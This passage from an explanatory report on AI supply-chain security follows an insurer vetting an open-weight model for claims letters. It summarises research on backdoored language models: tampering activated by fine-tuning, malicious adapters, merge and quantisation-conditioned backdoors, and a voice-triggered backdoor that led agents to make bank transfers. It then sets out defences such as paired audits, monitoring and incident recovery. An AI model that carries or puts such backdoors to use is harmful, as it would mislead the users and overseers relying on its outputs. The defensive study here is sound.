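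The insurer can look for this kind of bias without knowing its cause. It can send the assistant pairs of letters that differ only in the claimant's nationality or employer, and compare the recommendations. A company that uses a model to write software can vary the customer's name in its requests and compare the code, or leave the name out.

### Replies and the cost of exclusion

In July 2026, nearly 200 American start-ups asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight AI. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Many of these start-ups have an obvious interest in cheap models. On the other side, the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects companies to ignore security whenever a product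 costs less up front (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The two sides are closer than this suggests. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and federal contract work, with few waivers. They also want to keep them out of the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. Most private companies would still be free to use them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also found procurement bans and technical defences, but no blanket ban, as of mid-October. A buyer that supplies the US government should check its contracts before comparing models.

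How much a buyer loses by excluding a source depends on whether the buyer needs to hold the weights. CAISI's July 2026 results show that a buyer willing to use a hosted American model gives up little or no capability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
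| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. In April, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The gap was large in software work and small or absent on science questions, so it may not matter for claims letters.

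A buyer that wants to keep its data on its own servers faces a different choice. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking the committees had reviewed. This helps explain why the Stanford HAI brief of December 2025 described Chinese models as having caught up or even pulled ahead. The brief looked especially at open-weight models, while CAISI compared Chinese models with the best closed American ones.

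The evidence on price is mixed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that Chinese developers charge far less than their global competitors. But in CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. A model with a lower price per word can still cost more if it needs many more words to finish a task, so the insurer should measure the cost per finished letter. If exclusion added five cents to each of 100,000 letters a year, it would cost $5,000 a year, which the insurer can compare with the expected losses.

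### A backdoor planted by the maker

The chairmen's strongest point is about hidden behaviour, because a buyer's checks are least able to find a backdoor planted by the maker. The maker's hash and signature will match, since the backdoored file is the official release. Methods that compare a model with its base need a clean version, which the buyer doesn't have. The proofs of undetectable backdoors also assume an attacker who controls the weights, as the maker does.

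All of this applies equally to an American or European maker, or to an employee or intruder with access to its training systems. Excluding a country makes sense only if its makers are more likely to plant a backdoor, for instance because their government could order them to. The public evidence does not settle whether they are. Neither the blocked upload nor the Qwen3-Coder results establishes a deliberate backdoor, and the chairmen put some of their evidence in a classified annex that most buyers cannot read.

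The insurer can still work out how much the question affects its decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it would never detect a maker's backdoor.

| Yearly probability of harm from a maker's backdoor | Expected loss at $5 million | Expected loss at $0.5 million, with limited permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $500 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $500 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $5,000 |

People who believe the top row and people who believe the bottom row will disagree about the model regardless of the test results. Limited permissions make this disagreement matter less because they reduce even the pessimist's loss to $5,000.

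The right probability also depends on the buyer. A government with a backdoor in a popular model would risk exposing it with each use, so it would probably save the backdoor for valuable targets. A defence contractor therefore has more reason to exclude a maker on these grounds than an insurer that drafts claims letters. A national government may reasonably be stricter than either, because one backdoor could affect thousands of companies at once and each company considers only its own losses.

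A buyer that excludes a country has to define what the rule covers. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Luria cites an estimate that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. A rule based only on the seller's address would miss nearly all of these. The insurer would have to ask suppliers about every base model and merged parent, and decide whether a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs also counts.

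The rule should also treat a Chinese company's hosted service differently from its downloaded weights. If the insurer ran the weights on a disconnected server, the Chinese company could not see the claims letters or change the model. The remaining risk would be anything harmful the company had already put in the file.

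## Rechecking changed models and responding to a compromise

Suppose the insurer chooses the official open weights and limits what the assistant can do. It now has a hash for the compressed file, a chat template that a reviewer has read, and a set of test results. All of this evidence applies to one version, so if the contractor fine-tunes the model a little more next month, the new file will be untested.

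A version includes everything that affects the model's answers, so the approval should cover the weights, template, adapters, standing instructions, settings and serving software. An approval that named only the weights would still look valid after someone modified the wrapper around the weights, as in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*.

The next table shows what four common changes can do to an approved model.

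| Change | Can introduce | Can activate | Can weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Poisoned examples, private data | Behaviour hidden in the base model | Refusals of harmful requests, some backdoors |
| Adding an adapter | A backdoor in the adapter | Behaviour that needs both the adapter and a quantised base | Refusals |
| Merging | A backdoor from any parent | Harmful behaviour split between parents | Refusals, simple backdoors |
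| Quantisation | A backdoor from a tampered conversion tool | Behaviour hidden at full precision | Accuracy |

### Fine-tuning

Even well-intentioned fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and an attacker can make this much worse by tampering with the base model beforehand. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered models to behave normally until someone fine-tuned them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answered.

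| Fine-tuning data | Normal model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

A buyer who tested the tampered model on delivery would have found it slightly safer than the normal one. The attacker did not need to know what data the buyer would use, and nobody had to supply a trigger afterwards.

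The attack is less reliable than these figures suggest, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to the user's choices. In another test, a tampered 1-billion-parameter model inserted a company's name into 43.6% of its answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions. The rate fell to 8.8% when they trained an adapter instead, and to 0.6% when they doubled the learning rate. They did not test any model with more than 3 billion parameters. The tampering also left traces. The tampered 3-billion-parameter model scored 42.7% on a programming benchmark, compared with 56.7% for the official version.

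The paper's main advice is to test a model again after fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run could reveal it before the buyer pays for a long one. The paper also suggests quantising the model or adding random noise to its weights, either of which may activate the behaviour at a lower cost than fine-tuning.

A tampered base model can also put the buyer's data at risk. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that whoever provides the base model can plant a backdoor that later helps them extract the private data used to fine-tune it. None of the defences the researchers tried worked satisfactorily. The provider needs access to the fine-tuned model, so the risk is greater for a public chatbot than for a tool that only the insurer's staff can use.

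According to *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase simple backdoors, but attackers have since designed others that survive it or become active only after it.

### Adapters and merges

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters of a common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* points out that users often deploy them after no more than a quick check.

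An attacker can combine a malicious adapter with a useful one without further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its performance on the advertised task hardly changed. A Llama model in the same study refused at most 2% of harmful requests even before the attack, so a low refusal rate would not have been evidence of tampering in that model. The buyer therefore needs to measure the base model's refusal rate first, to have something to compare against.

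Merging whole models can also pass on a backdoor. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor designed for merging into one model, then merged that model with clean ones. The trigger worked in more than 90% of attempts across three model families and four merging methods, and it worked every time when they merged models for six tasks. By contrast, merging cut the success rate of an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor from 100% to 0%.

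Yuan and colleagues tried three defences. The first, rewording each input, cut the attack's success rate to between 38% and 45%. The second compared the model's output with that of a reference model and corrected suspicious words. This stopped a backdoor that produced a fixed word, but a backdoor that changed the model's classification still succeeded about 70% of the time. The defence also cut ordinary accuracy on one task from about 85% to 57%. The third, fine-tuning the merged model on a few clean examples and then pruning it, had no effect on the backdoor.

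A merged model can be harmful even if each parent model seems acceptable. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of models so that the changes combined into an attack when the models were merged. The merged models answered 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merges of the unaltered models. A merging method designed to preserve safety failed because it gave nearly all the weight to one parent, so it did not really merge the two.

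This attack works only if the same person tampers with both parents and the buyer merges those two. The tampering also affected the parents themselves more than the paper implies. One altered Llama 2 model answered 26.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, and the general knowledge score of one Mistral model fell from 64.1% to 48.1%. A buyer who compared them with the official versions would probably have noticed. Nobody can make that comparison for the start-up's insurance model, because the legal-writing model that went into it no longer exists.

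### Quantisation

Rounding changes every weight slightly, and an attacker can plan for those changes. Researchers first showed this with image models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a replication in which a backdoor was dormant at 32-bit precision but succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8-bit. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) calls such backdoors "quantisation-conditioned".

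Quantisation attacks also work in GGUF, the format the insurer will receive. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked three language models across nine GGUF data types. The models appeared benign at full precision, but after quantisation insecure code became 88.7 percentage points more common, planted content 85.0 points and refusals of harmless requests 30.1 points.

In those attacks, the attacker supplies the whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, needed to supply only an adapter. The base model was genuine, and so was the program that quantised it. They tested adapters for three tasks:

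| Task and base model | Planted error | Success at full precision | Success with five quantisation methods | Success with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation, Llama 3.1 8B | Banned content marked safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 24.7–94.3% |
| Financial sentiment, Mistral 7B | Bad news marked neutral | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 39.0–99.7% |
| Choosing a software function, Qwen3 4B | Wrong function called | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 32.8–96.0% |

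The honest adapter made the same error equally often, so the 7.3% in the first row is not a sign of tampering. The last column covers settings the researchers had not used when preparing the adapters. The attack also transferred to GGUF, with success rates of 44.0% and 55.2% on the two tasks they tested, but only 12% to 16% with an 8-bit method.

A tampered conversion tool is another risk. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tool that adds a backdoor while quantising a clean model and leaves the original file unchanged. If the insurer repeats the contractor's conversion on a second machine with the same tampered tool, the two converted files will match even though both contain the backdoor. The insurer should therefore get its own copy of the tool from the official source and check the hash.

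These results complicate some official advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list pruning, compression and fine-tuning among the techniques that can reduce some poisoning and malware attacks, for example by disrupting malware hidden in the weights. But quantisation is a form of compression, so a buyer who follows this advice needs to test the model both before and after changing it.

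### Rechecking a new version

The joint guidance also recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new version before adding it. The insurer can configure its servers to load only files whose hashes are in the registry, and can use the following procedure to add a new version.

1. Record who made the change, when and why, with the old and new hashes, the settings and any new parent or dataset.
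2. Repeat the file and origin checks on every part that changed, including the tools that made the change.
3. Run the approved version and the new one on the same protected test set and compare their answers.
4. Scan the exact files that will run in production.

The third step needs more than two overall scores. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit, which gives both versions the same inputs and counts the answers that become wrong:

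newly wrong rate = answers right before and wrong now ÷ all answers in the group

The audit calculates this separately for each group of inputs and rejects the new version if any group exceeds a set tolerance. Here is an invented example with 1,000 claims letters:

| Type of claim | Letters | Approved version correct | New version correct | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage | 60 | 57 | 39 | 20 |
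| Everything else | 940 | 893 | 911 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 25 |

Both versions are 95% accurate overall, but the new version gets wrong a third of the water damage letters that the old one got right. Improvements elsewhere offset these errors.

In the researchers' experiments, the audit caught the malicious adapters in every trial for 14 of 15 combinations of task and quantisation method, and in 99% of trials for the remaining one. It wrongly rejected honest adapters at most 4% of the time. The attacks were easy to detect because each changed a large share of the answers in a whole category. The researchers set the tolerance at 50% for two of the three tasks, and at that level the insurer would have accepted the version in the table. The audit could also miss a backdoor with a much narrower target.

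A tolerance also has to allow for the damage a change can do without any attack. With one quantisation method, the clean sentiment adapter's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 78.7%. The insurer can measure this damage by making the same change with trusted parts, such as quantising the official model without the new adapter. Both versions should run with randomness turned off so that chance does not produce differences.

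The contractor should not see the test set, because a model trained on those letters would pass even if it had other faults. The insurer should store the letters, the correct answers and the approved version's outputs where only a few people can change them, and keep their hashes somewhere else. It should also add new letters for each recheck, including some for any category the change was meant to improve.

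For the last step, scanning only the uncompressed model is not enough. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that researchers have evaluated most backdoor defences only at full precision, so a scanner's published detection rate may not apply to a compressed model. The insurer should scan both versions if it can, and repeat its test of the scanner using a compressed model with a planted backdoor.

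The full set of checks would be excessive for a corrected spelling mistake in the standing instructions. The insurer could use these rules:

| Change | Checks |
|---|---|
| New base model, outside adapter, merge, or weights from a new supplier | Full set, including data, origin, files, backdoors and misleading inputs |
| Fine-tuning of an approved model on new data | Data checks, paired audit, backdoor scan, tests for refusals and data extraction |
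| New quantisation method, settings or tool | Tool and file checks, paired audit, scan of the final file |
| New template, standing instructions or wrapper | Line-by-line comparison, paired audit, prompt injection tests |
| Update to serving software | Package checks and a short paired audit |
| New tool or wider permissions for the assistant | Prompt injection tests and a new estimate of the possible loss |

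After several small changes, the insurer should compare the latest version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that passed the full set of checks. Otherwise ten changes could each stay within the tolerance but together make the model much worse. The insurer can install an urgent security update after a short test and run the remaining checks that week.

### What monitoring can reveal

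A backdoor that all of these checks miss may still become apparent in use. To investigate one, the insurer needs a log of each letter, the complete text the model received, its answer, any tool calls, and the hash of the version used. The complete text would show any instructions that a malicious template had added.

Logs are most useful when the bad output is itself unusual. An assistant that drafts letters should not need to write system commands. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a filter for such commands caught 144 of 145 malicious outputs and raised no false alarms. The same filter would miss a recommendation to pay a fraudulent claim, which looks like any other recommendation.

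A rare trigger barely affects the totals. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 letters a year and recommends payment for 60% of them. A backdoor makes it recommend payment for all 40 letters from one repair shop, when it should have done so for 24. The 16 extra recommendations raise the overall rate from 60% to 60.016%. The normal variation from chance is about

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.15 percentage points

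so the change is only about a tenth of the usual fluctuation, and no sensible alarm would detect it.

The same 40 letters stand out if the insurer groups its results by repair shop. It would expect 24 recommendations, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 40 is more than five standard deviations too high. But if the insurer compares 2,000 shops of this size, about three honest ones will exceed three standard deviations by chance, so staff need to read the letters before accusing anyone. Grouping won't reveal the attack if the trigger is a phrase that the attacker uses with many shops. Staff could instead review a random sample of paid claims and search the log for wording that the bad claims share.

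Some triggers, such as a person's voice, don't appear in the log. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models that were triggered by one person's natural voice. In one test, a transcription model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 96.9% of that person's transcripts. The AI agents that read the transcripts carried out the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Someone reading the log would see the request but assume the caller had made it. An insurer that takes claims by phone should therefore keep some recordings, where the law allows, and compare them with the transcripts.

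Monitoring compares a model's behaviour with a reference for normal behaviour, and the joint guidance warns that this comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned or otherwise compromised the reference data. The reference could be compromised even if no intruder touches the test set. If the insurer uses last year's results as the reference and the backdoor was already active then, the repair shop's 100% payment rate becomes the expected value, and a clean replacement model would trigger the alarm. The reference should come from claims that staff decided without seeing the assistant's recommendation.

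### From notice to recovery

The guidance tells organisations to prepare an incident response plan for their AI supply chain, but it does not set out recovery steps. The following example shows what such a plan could contain.

The official model's maker reports that an intruder altered the weights in one revision of version 1.1. The insurer's contractor installed that revision eight weeks ago. The insurer first confirms the notice through the maker's website or a known contact, because an attacker could send a false warning to get customers to install a malicious "fixed" version. The insurer also asks the maker for the affected hashes, the date of the break-in and what else the intruder could reach.

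The insurer searches its inventory for every copy of the revision and everything made from it. It finds the compressed model in the claims assistant, an adapter that the contractor trained on the same revision to sort complaints, and a small model that learned to route emails by imitating the assistant. Each has its own hash, so searching for the hash given in the maker's notice would miss all three. The insurer also looks for copies in backups, on test servers and with the contractor, and for training data that the compromised model wrote or labelled.

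**The insurer isolates the affected systems**, starting with any that can send data or take actions. It disconnects these from the network, stops pending payments that the assistant recommended, and has staff handle new letters. It keeps the files and logs because investigators will need them to work out what happened. Before switching off a server, it should ask the investigators whether they need a copy of the server's memory.

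**Replacing credentials.** If the revision contained code, or an agent could run commands, the insurer should assume that the attacker has every password and access key the machine could read. It should first isolate the affected servers so that malware can't steal the replacements, then cancel the old credentials and issue new ones from a clean machine. If only the weights changed and the assistant had no tools, credential theft is much less likely, but the insurer should still replace any credentials that appeared in the model's instructions or documents.

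To restore an approved version, the insurer takes version 1.0 from internal storage and compares its hash with the one in the registry. It also checks that the intruder did not have access to the maker's systems when the maker released version 1.0, since an older version may also be compromised. The template and software may have changed since version 1.0 was approved, so the insurer runs the paired audit on the whole system before reconnecting it. At first, staff can review every recommendation above a certain sum.

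At 100,000 letters a year, the compromised version handled about 15,400 in eight weeks. The insurer can review those decisions by running the letters through version 1.0 and having staff read the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 3%, staff would have about 460 letters to read, which would take about 77 hours at ten minutes each. The insurer may also have to notify regulators, claimants or its own customers, and its lawyers should check the deadlines on the first day.

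**Deciding whether to retrain.** The contractor could try to clean the complaint-sorting adapter, but the evidence on cleaning is mixed. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, one method reduced a backdoor's success rate to 0%, but a single epoch (one pass through the training data) in a reactivation test brought it back to 100%. Adapters that the researchers had retrained on clean examples stayed at 0% after one epoch but reached 41.7% to 66.7% after two. Li, Zhu and colleagues had better results when they fine-tuned their malicious adapters on the quantised base with up to 256 trusted examples, which cut the average success rate to between 0% and 5.9%. But the insurer, unlike these researchers, does not know which behaviour to measure.

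Training a new adapter on version 1.0 is safer, and it takes little work if the contractor kept the training data and settings. The same applies to the email model, but its training examples came from the compromised assistant, so the contractor needs to generate them again with version 1.0 or have staff check them. If the maker had found only a malicious template and the weights still matched a trusted hash, replacing the template would be enough.

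The next table uses invented figures to compare the work an insurer with 12 language-model systems would have to do with and without a complete inventory.

| Task | Complete inventory | No inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Find affected systems | 2 hours to search for the revision and its descendants | 3 weeks to examine servers and question suppliers |
| Isolate systems | 3 systems | All 12, until staff can clear them |
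| Replace credentials | 9 credentials listed for those systems | About 60, some found only when something stops working |
| Choose a version to restore | Approved file already in storage | New download and a full set of checks |
| Review past letters | 15,400 | Up to 100,000, because nobody knows when the revision arrived |

Without an inventory, the insurer could still search its servers for the compromised model's hash, but it would miss models derived from it. Tools that estimate a model's parents from its weights might find some of these. A supplier's product could also contain the compromised model under another name, and the insurer would find out only if the supplier knew and told the insurer.

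The insurer can test its plan once or twice a year. It can pick a model revision at random, pretend that the maker has just reported it as compromised, and time how long staff take to find every system that depends on that revision and restore one of them from storage.
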